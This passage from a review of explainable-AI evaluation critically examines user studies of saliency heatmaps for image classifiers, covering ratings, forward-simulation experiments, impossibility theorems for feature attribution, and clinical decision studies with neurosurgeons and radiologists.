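Ratings dispense with the outline and ask people about the heatmap directly. Usually participants read a statement and mark how strongly they agree, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the researchers average the answers. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adapted two statements from a published satisfaction scale:

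- "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision."
- "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

Rating an explanation is different from rating one's trust in the model, and higher trust isn't always better. Ribeiro and colleagues' heatmaps for the husky classifier succeeded by lowering students' trust in it, because the classifier was bad. Trust ratings are a useful score only alongside a measure of whether the model deserves trust.

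People who answer the first statement are reporting whether they feel they understand the model. They can feel this and still predict its output wrongly, so the feeling needs to be tested separately.

### What people reward when they rate heatmaps

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared ratings with annotations of the same images. They used Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, they had an exact outline of the animal and a graded mask. To make each mask, they asked ten people to mark the most representative areas and gave more weight to areas that more people chose. A separate group of 200 people rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the animal, from 1 to 10.

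The ratings correlated more strongly with the heatmaps' agreement with the graded masks (0.428) than with their agreement with the outlines (0.268). The annotators had often marked faces, whereas an outline gives a paw and a face equal weight. People apparently gave higher ratings to heatmaps that marked the parts they would have chosen themselves. But a correlation of 0.428 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings, so most of what influenced the raters was not in the masks.

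Mohseni and colleagues found signs of several biases:

- No participant gave any heatmap a rating below 3, although some heatmaps agreed very poorly with both kinds of annotation. These were photographs with several animals in which the heatmap marked only one.
- Participants gave LIME's blocky patches lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth glow, and the difference didn't match how well the heatmaps agreed with the annotations.
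- Participants were more critical of heatmaps that missed part of the animal than of heatmaps that spilled over into the background.

The evidence for the last bias is indirect. The researchers compared the slopes of two lines relating ratings to errors, and such slopes also depend on how much each kind of error varied. If the bias is real, the raters would have been strict about the less informative error. In the polyp study, heatmaps that spilled over onto surrounding tissue went with wrong diagnoses, while missed parts of the polyp had no consistent meaning. The raters might also have accepted a heatmap that marked both the husky and the snow, and so overlooked the sign that the classifier was relying on the background.

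The participants were paid online workers who looked at images of cats and dogs, and Mohseni and colleagues warn that experts with a real task may behave differently. They also state that their benchmark assumes the heatmaps are faithful and isn't meant to test whether they are.

### Tidy heatmaps from less accurate models

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient heatmaps from three versions of a classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus a step that blurs the patterns inside the network. Each student rated 60 heatmaps, made from 20 images of clothing and everyday objects, without knowing which version had produced them.

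| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on object images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students put the least trust in the ordinary version, which was the most accurate on unaltered images. Their trust was partly justified, because the other two versions were much better at classifying images deliberately altered to cause errors. On the object images, accuracy under such an attack was 4.8% for the ordinary version and about 54% for the others. But the students can't have based their answers on either kind of accuracy, because a gradient map doesn't show it.

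Faithfulness doesn't explain the ratings well either. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with a score based on ROAD, the perturbation test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. The three versions scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on the clothing images, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on the object images. These differences are small compared with the rise in ratings of more than a full point on a five-point scale, although scores from different networks are only roughly comparable.

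In their comments, the students called the ordinary version's heatmaps "too noisy" and praised the blurred version's for matching the object better. A reader can take in a few smooth regions at a glance, while scattered dots have no obvious meaning, even if the network really does respond to scattered pixels. A heatmap that traces a familiar shape also fits what the reader already believes about how to recognise a shirt or a frog.

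### What ratings measure well

Readability depends on both the heatmap and its reader, so asking readers is a reasonable way to measure it. If most people find a heatmap too noisy to interpret, it is unlikely to help them, however faithful it is. The students' ratings are good evidence that blurring makes gradient maps easier to read. They also show that the maps still needed much improvement, since even the best average rating for trust was barely above the middle of the scale.

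Ratings also measure whether people accept a tool and are willing to use it, which affects whether it has any benefit. Thijssen and colleagues attribute the limited use of AI for diagnosing small polyps partly to endoscopists' lack of trust, and cite earlier research in which trust was a main factor in whether endoscopists accepted such tools. A hospital choosing between two systems has good reason to ask its doctors which one they would use.

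However, people's acceptance of a tool is a poor guide to whether they should accept it. Mohseni and colleagues cite one experiment in which misleading explanations significantly increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice, and another in which trust and acceptance didn't predict how well people performed with an AI system. Some studies, such as the one by Kares and colleagues, therefore measure trust separately from ability.

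Ratings are least likely to mislead when people compare heatmaps that contain the same information. A designer might show one heatmap in two colour schemes, or with and without the photograph behind it, and ask which is clearer. People then can't prefer one display because it makes the model look better. When the heatmaps come from different methods or different models, as they did in both rating studies, people may prefer one just because it looks most like what they expected to see.

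## Whether heatmaps help people predict the model

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, tests whether heatmaps have helped them understand the model correctly. Someone who has learned that a classifier uses snow to identify wolves should predict "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

Colin and colleagues explain why prediction is a sign of understanding with the example of a linear classifier, which people consider easy to interpret because they can work out its output for any input. By the same standard, someone who has grasped the rule behind a deep network's outputs should be able to apply it to photographs they haven't seen. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* points out that this prediction task tests faithfulness and readability together. People will usually predict badly if the heatmaps are misleading or if nobody can make sense of accurate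 ones, so bad predictions don't show which problem is responsible.

### Asking for the output, not the truth

When a model is nearly always right, people can predict its output without understanding it. If a classifier labels 95% of photographs correctly, a participant who simply names the animal in each one will score 95%. Colin and colleagues avoided this in two of their three tasks by choosing photographs so that the classifier mislabelled half of them. A participant who names the real animal then scores only 50%.

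*Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026) reports a pilot study in which 33 people tried to pick a bird's true species and the classifier's answer. Following the *HIVE* protocol, they chose among four candidates with the explanations in view. They picked the true species in 40.4% of cases with Grad-CAM and 43.4% with the paper's own part-based explanations. They picked the classifier's answer in 38.4% of cases with Grad-CAM and 51.5% with the part-based explanations. Asking only for the species would have missed most of the difference between the two methods. The evidence is still thin. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, and the only significant difference the paper reports is from a third method. The part-based explanations also come built into their own classifier, which may simply be easier to predict.

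### Heatmaps that give away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the task, people see the explanation along with the input. Colin and colleagues point out that a heatmap method could then get a perfect score by encoding the predicted class, for example by colouring the top of the picture for "wolf" and the bottom for "husky".

Ordinary heatmaps can also reveal the answer. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs that each contained at least two objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. This tests whether a heatmap points clearly at one object. But an outline of the right object would also score perfectly, even if the person who drew it knew nothing about the model except the class.

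In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) showed people a heatmap or a sketch of a face for a fraction of a second and asked which expression it conveyed. They describe this as a test of communication, not forward simulation. They left the photograph out of most of their visualisations because people can read the expression from the face itself when a heatmap lies on top of it.

The usual remedy is to show heatmaps during training but not during the test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with tabular data, and complained that researchers ran forward simulation in too many different ways. Colin and colleagues used the same approach but objected that participants in the earlier design saw the true labels during training, which could bias them. They also objected that the same people took the test first without explanations and then with them,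 so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

### An early test with cats and horses

When Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues wrote *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they knew of no earlier user study of heatmaps for these networks. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but only for the examples.

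People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The network's mistakes were especially hard to predict. Across all groups, participants were right about 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The 14 photographs comprised six correct detections, four false alarms and four misses, so a person who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have scored 71%. Participants couldn't know the mix, but even the group with heatmaps scored below 71%, which shows how little they had learned about when the network would respond.

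The heatmaps did change what people noticed. In the group that saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features that participants thought the network used were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the group without them. The heatmap group also mentioned the background and colours less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect this may be a disadvantage, because a network can also be sensitive to contrast or lighting, which no single region of the picture contains.

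### The experiment of Colin and colleagues

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person did one of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relies on the background, to see whether heatmaps reveal a bias.
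- Leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, to see whether heatmaps reveal a strategy that laypeople don't know.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses, to see whether heatmaps help people understand its failures.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and a baseline group saw none. A control group saw the maps made without the classifier, which mark whatever stands out in a photograph. This control was important because any coloured overlay might make people look at the photographs more carefully.

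Participants completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, and all but the baseline group also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs, shown without heatmaps. They could look back at the five examples while predicting, so the task depended less on memory.

The researchers scored each method by its utility after K training photographs:

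Utility-K = P( ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x) ) / P( ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x) )

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a new photograph x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who studied K photographs with heatmaps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who studied the same photographs without them. The overall utility score is the area under the Utility-K curve across the three rounds. For these data, it is about equal to average accuracy with heatmaps divided by average accuracy without them. People who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps of huskies and wolves averaged 82.5% accuracy and the baseline group averaged 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.34.

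| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients (Saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a result significantly better than the baseline. Grad-CAM's gain on huskies is large, at about 21 percentage points, and the control map rules out people just being more attentive as the cause. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control's 0.95 that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That may be true, but the difference is only about three percentage points, and they don't report it as significant.

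Plain gradients were among the least useful maps for huskies and among the most useful for leaves. The researchers suggest that this depends on the size of the features each classifier uses. The husky classifier relies on large areas of background, which a gradient map breaks up into scattered dots. The leaf classifier seems to rely on veins and edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, nobody can pick the most useful method without already knowing something about what the model uses.

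None of the methods helped with the foxes. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as Grad-CAM's on the huskies.

### Do better deletion scores mean more useful heatmaps?

Colin and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps failed on foxes because they were less faithful there. They computed deletion scores for each method on each task and compared them with utility. The fox heatmaps scored no worse than the others. Across methods, the relation between deletion and utility was weak and perhaps negative, since the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. In an appendix, they report that insertion and μFidelity, which relates heatmap scores to the effect of altering random sets of pixels, predicted utility no better than deletion did.

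They conclude that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to reduce usefulness. The data are too weak to support this. They tested only six methods, so the correlation for each task is based on six points and has to be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be statistically significant. Each utility score is also an estimate from only about 30 people, and deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

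The comparison is a good reason not to choose a heatmap for users by its deletion score alone. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The control maps brought no clear benefit in any task. A more direct test would deliberately vary the heatmaps' accuracy, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does for time series.

A heatmap's simplicity predicted its usefulness somewhat better. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file. For huskies, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the rest.

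### Where the model looks but not what it sees there

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heatmap shows where in an image the evidence is, but not what the evidence is. This would matter less for huskies and wolves, because snow and grass look so different that people only need to know where to look.

To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked as most important in the two classes. They then measured how alike the patches looked, using a neural network-based score that approximates human judgements of similarity. The patches scored 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all methods and tasks, the more alike the patches were, the less the heatmaps helped. The researchers suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, however faithful they are.

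The leaf task doesn't fit such a threshold very well. The patches marked by integrated gradients scored 0.411, as high as any in the fox task, yet those heatmaps significantly improved people's predictions. The three tasks also differ in their classifiers and in how familiar the subject is, so similarity may not be why the foxes were harder.

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), who worked on the experiment, considers another possible reason, that networks reason too differently from people. The thesis takes up both ideas. For the first, it describes methods that explain a network through concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many images. One of these methods, CRAFT, extracts the patterns automatically and estimates how important each one is.

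If heatmaps fail on foxes because they don't show what the evidence is, concept-based explanations should help. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three concept-based methods and 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Its own method finds the internal features behind an output and shows which image regions activate them. One feature responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, which suggests that it detects a triangular shape, something a heatmap of a single fox couldn't reveal.

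Two concept-based methods, VisionLogic and CRAFT, were scored on the same measure, where 1 is the utility of no explanation. VisionLogic scored 1.25 for huskies and wolves, 1.10 for otters and beavers, and 0.98 for foxes. CRAFT scored 0.89, 1.00 and 0.92. So concepts didn't help with the foxes either, and CRAFT did worse than no explanation even on the huskies and wolves. This counts against the idea that heatmaps fail only because they lack information about what the model sees.

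It isn't strong evidence, though, because people without explanations already predicted 86% of the fox outputs correctly, compared with 60% in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. Utility is a ratio, so a baseline of 86% limits it to about 1.17 even if people make no mistakes. This limit also makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. VisionLogic on otters and beavers and Grad-CAM on leaves both scored 1.10, but people were right 98% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second.

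### What nobody can infer from a single heatmap

Predicting outputs for new photographs requires people to form a general rule from a few examples. Some researchers instead ask how the model would respond to a changed version of the same input, which is a narrower question and closer to what a heatmap describes. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict a classifier's response to new combinations of patches from a photograph they had studied. Hase and Bansal showed people randomly altered inputs.

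Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, worked out what even a perfect reasoner could infer about such changes from a heatmap. Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of the snow, which is 0.8 in the photograph. The "wolf" score is 0.9 at that brightness and 0.2 at zero. If a heatmap method compares the photograph with black, and its scores must sum to the difference in output, it has to give the snow a score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The heatmap would be the same whether the "wolf" score was rising, falling or flat around a brightness of 0.8, so nobody could infer from it whether slightly brighter snow would make "wolf" more likely.

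The theorems generalise this example to methods with two properties. Let f be the model, x the input, Φⱼ the heatmap score of feature j, and μ a distribution of baseline inputs that the method compares x with.

- A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline: Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score equals the score the method would give it for its own function alone.

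Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorems also rest on two assumptions. First, feature j can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond the range xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that interval but outside the range. Second, for any local behaviour in question, the class of possible models includes every model that follows this behaviour within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

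Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any heatmap score and any local behaviour, some possible model has both. A feature with a score of zero may have a strong effect nearby, and one with a high score may have none. It follows that no rule can reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", from the heatmap alone. For every such rule:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

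Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all possible models that show the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all those that show the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result describes the worst case, and the models in the proof may be unlike any that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme cases. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, they proved that the sign of the heatmap score gives the wrong direction for the local effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on three collections of small images and tried to infer from heatmaps how changing single pixels would affect the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. So were plain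 gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorems don't cover, although the latter three did much better on some tabular data. But people rarely use a heatmap to ask about one pixel, so the image results are little evidence about larger regions, such as a patch of snow. For a small enough change, plain gradients provably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

The theorems are consistent with the experiment with leaves, in which integrated gradients helped people, because they concern inferences from one heatmap, and those participants saw 15 photographs with both heatmaps and outputs. People also have expectations about how classifiers behave. Someone who sees several heatmaps that mark snow will assume that snow generally favours "wolf", without considering that slightly brighter snow might have the opposite effect. This assumption is often right and makes the heatmaps useful,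 but it comes from the person, and the heatmap may not show when it is wrong. The theorems don't apply to Grad-CAM, the most useful method on huskies, because it discards negative values and so isn't complete.

For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try n random values of it within a distance δ. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least:

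1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a probability of 92%. Ten features together need roughly 20,000 tries, so it helps to know where to start. Geng and colleagues use Grad-CAM heatmaps to find regions that may activate an internal feature, and their program accepts a region only if blurring it switches the feature off.

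## Whether heatmaps improve people's decisions

Someone who can predict a classifier's output may still make bad decisions with its help. A ranger sorting wildlife photographs can already see the classifier's label and has to decide whether to believe it. If the classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", a heatmap that marks the snow might make the ranger suspicious, while one that marks the muzzle might make the mistake look reasonable. Decision tests measure how often people get the final answer right.

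### Which comparison isolates the heatmap

A complete study of a heatmap's effect on decisions has four conditions:

| Condition | What the decision is based on |
|---|---|
| Person alone | The image |
| AI alone | The AI's output, with no person involved |
| Person with AI output | The image and the AI's output |
| Person with AI output and heatmap | The image, the AI's output and the heatmap |

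To measure what a heatmap adds, a study has to compare people who see the model's output with people who see both the output and the heatmap. If it compares people who see both with people who see neither, it counts the output's effect as the heatmap's. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 82 of 100 scans correctly and an AI diagnoses 88. A doctor who copied the AI's answers would get six more scans right without looking at a heatmap.

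Testing the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. If the doctor and the AI together get 87 scans right, the AI has helped, because the doctor gets fewer right alone, but the AI by itself would have got slightly more right.

### Accepting or rejecting a classifier's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested all of these conditions except the person alone. They showed 320 lay users photographs with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the users judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each user worked with one kind of help:

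- the confidence score only
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximise the class score
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and doesn't use the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph

All groups saw the confidence score, along with a short definition and three sample images of the predicted class. In the AI-alone condition, a program accepted every label above a fixed confidence threshold and rejected the rest.

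On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the AI alone was right 80.79% of the time. Users with only confidence scores reached 84.79%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77%. On dog breeds, the AI alone reached 81.14%, and users with confidence scores did worse, with or without heatmaps. Only the group shown three similar images did better than the AI, at 82.88%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most people know enough about everyday objects to correct a classifier, but not enough about dog breeds.

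These percentages for people are estimates. The test used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard photographs, and the classifier had mislabelled half of each kind. A photograph counted as easy if the classifier was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as hard if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The researchers weighted people's results by how common each kind of photograph is in the full collection. Without this weighting, Grad-CAM users were right on 73.9% of the ImageNet photographs and users who saw only confidence scores were right on 73.2%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

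The comparison with the AI alone is also uneven. The AI's 80.79% covers the whole collection, whereas the estimates for people leave out about a fifth of it, where the classifier's confidence fell between the chosen ranges. Of the remaining ImageNet photographs, 75% are easy, and the threshold gets all of those right by definition and all the hard ones wrong. If it is right about half of the medium ones (17%), it scores about 84%, roughly the same as people with confidence scores. So the evidence that people improved on the AI is weaker than a direct comparison with 80.79% suggests. For dog breeds, the same calculation puts people even further behind.

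### Catching errors or just agreeing more

Heatmaps can make people more accurate just by making them agree with the AI more often, without helping them catch a single mistake. Results for correct and incorrect labels therefore need to be separate. These are the results for unaltered photographs:

| Help given | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
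|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

The heatmaps computed from the classifier made users accept more correct labels, but not reject more wrong ones. On dog breeds, users with Extremal Perturbation accepted 79.0% of the correct labels and 67.5% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. This readiness to accept labels also explains why the weighted estimate for ImageNet is so much higher than the raw result. Most photographs in the full collection have correct labels, so the weighting raises the score of any group that accepts labels readily.

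The three similar images improved both kinds of judgement on ImageNet by giving people something to compare. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, users could see that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. On dogs, however, similar images also led users to accept more wrong labels, probably because the confused breeds look nearly identical to a layperson.

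The researchers also altered some photographs slightly to mislead the classifier. On altered dog photographs, users who saw only confidence scores caught the most errors, because heatmaps and similar images both tended to make people agree with the wrong label. Across all dog photographs, altered or not, users who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps were right 56.7% of the time, significantly less often than users who saw only confidence scores (61.7%).

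A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers also favoured similar images. The six who used them were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. The groups were tiny, and no researcher worked with confidence scores alone, so the test can't show whether Grad-CAM made them more or less accurate.

### A heatmap that contains nothing about the classifier

Across all the ImageNet photographs, altered and unaltered, users were right 72.1% of the time with the heatmap made without the classifier, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation. None of these differences was significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about four points.

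This result shows a problem with judging an explanation solely by whether it improves decisions. By that standard, the control heatmap explains the classifier about as well as Grad-CAM does, even though the control heatmap would look the same for a different classifier.

A more modest reading is that no heatmap helped much, since users who saw only confidence scores reached 72.4% on the same photographs. The tie would then be weak evidence on whether false heatmaps can be useful. Under either reading, the experiment provides no evidence that information about the classifier improved people's decisions. The control map did worse in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, where people had to predict the classifier's output. This makes sense, because that task requires knowledge of the classifier, while judging a label mostly requires knowledge of birds or dogs.

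Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether users made better decisions when a heatmap overlapped more with a box that people had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, users' accuracy correlated with three overlap measures at 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The researchers didn't correlate users' accuracy with deletion or insertion scores, so these results don't show whether perturbation tests predict better decisions. The evidence about overlap is also limited. The results cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" here just means how often users accepted the label. Only a few users judged each photograph, which makes any correlation look weaker.

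### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* used two tasks to test whether heatmaps reveal errors. In the first, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

In the second task, participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For bird photographs, they picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Participants also tried to identify which class the classifier had chosen, and did so correctly for 69.2% of the photographs it got right and 53.6% of those it got wrong. The bird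 heatmaps thus gave people some idea of what the classifier had chosen but almost no idea of whether the choice was right.

Few participants could identify the birds and none saw the class names, so this design removes the usual advantage of already knowing the answer. But it has no condition that shows the AI's output without a heatmap, so it tests whether heatmaps contain any visible sign of an error, not whether they improve on a label and a confidence score. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises other objections, including that *HIVE*'s questionnaires ask for fine-grained ratings of vague criteria. Most of these objections concern networks that explain their predictions by comparing a photograph with stored examples, so they matter less for the choice between four Grad-CAM heatmaps.

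Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving. If heatmaps don't help people catch errors, users who choose a less accurate model because it provides them get little benefit.

A heatmap could help people decide whether to use a model at all, even if it doesn't help with single photographs. An engineer needs to notice only once that the husky classifier relies on snow, which most students noticed in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues. But Nguyen and colleagues report that in another debugging experiment, by Adebayo and colleagues, people relied heavily on the model's predicted labels rather than on the heatmaps.

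### Clinical studies and what they compare

Most studies of experts' decisions come from medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Thirty-seven used heatmaps or similar maps. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

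Of 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. The count covers every kind of explanation, and the reviewers accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all, so a reported improvement may not be due to the explanation. In one of their examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of the gain came from the AI's output.

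### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

That example comes from Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to judge whether brain tumours on MRI scans were of the most aggressive grade. Each was assigned 25 scans and judged each scan three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the answer and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The AI classified 22 of the 25 scans correctly.

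| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% |
| AI alone | 88.0% |
| Neurosurgeon with AI output | 87.7% |
| Neurosurgeon with AI output and heatmap | 88.5% |

The AI's answer significantly improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy. The heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35). With or without the heatmap, neurosurgeons who saw the AI's answer were not significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

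Ud Din and colleagues note that 31% of the changes prompted by the heatmaps were wrong, but that was four of only 13 changes among 759 decisions. The other nine were correct, so the heatmaps produced a net gain of five correct decisions. When the neurosurgeons saw the AI's answer, they changed 44 decisions, and eight of those changes (18%) were wrong. With so few changes after the heatmap, the difference between 31% and 18% could easily be due to chance.

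The decisions on scans that the AI got wrong are more informative. The neurosurgeons got 50 of these 89 decisions right before they saw the AI's answer, 42 after they saw it, and 43 after they also saw the heatmap. The heatmap therefore did almost nothing to undo the harm caused by the AI's mistakes. However, these decisions come from only three scans, which may not be typical of the AI's errors.

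The order of the steps could have affected the result in either direction. The heatmap always came last, so the neurosurgeons had an extra look at the scan, which should have made the heatmap seem more helpful. But they had already answered twice by then and may have been reluctant to change their minds. A heatmap shown together with the AI's answer might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

A poor choice of heatmap method is a less likely explanation. Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it was the most truthful to the model in an automated test. The researchers think the heatmaps failed because they marked regions without describing the clinical features in them, so a doctor who disagreed with the AI had no reasoning from it to compare with their own. Of the 35 neurosurgeons, 23 asked for a heatmap on fewer than 30% of the scans. The neurosurgeons were more likely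 to ask when they disagreed with the AI.

### Three radiologists who read every scan twice

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their reading time fell by about 25%, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which works out to a drop from about 30 mistakes per radiologist to about one.

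The study did not test radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis without a heatmap. When a heatmap highlights a small nodule, a radiologist can infer that the AI found something there, even without a label. One version of the classifier made only seven mistakes on a test set of 912 images, so a radiologist who worked out its diagnosis and copied it could have scored about 99% without considering whether the explanation made sense. The improvement may therefore have come from learning an accurate AI's diagnosis rather than from the heatmap's explanation of it.

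The repeated reading is also a problem, because every radiologist saw every image a second time, always with the heatmap. People often notice on a second look what they missed on the first, and they read familiar images faster, so both the higher accuracy and the shorter reading time could have occurred without any AI. If the 912 images were the classifier's test set, they came from 24 patients with 38 images each, and remembering one patient could have helped with dozens of images. Nady and colleagues don't mention a break between the readings or a group that read the images twice without heatmaps.

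A better design would first show some scans with the AI's diagnosis alone and others with the diagnosis and a heatmap, then swap the conditions after several weeks. The review describes a crossover experiment by Natali and colleagues, in which each participant worked under both conditions. It found no improvement in accuracy when 16 orthopaedists saw heatmaps as well as the AI's predictions.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

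In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays with an AI that was right in only 12 of 21 cases. They first saw the X-ray alone, then a heatmap, and later the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and it didn't help the students with X-rays that showed an abnormality. A study with a very accurate AI, like the one the three radiologists used, has too few AI errors to show how feedback affects accuracy when the AI is wrong.

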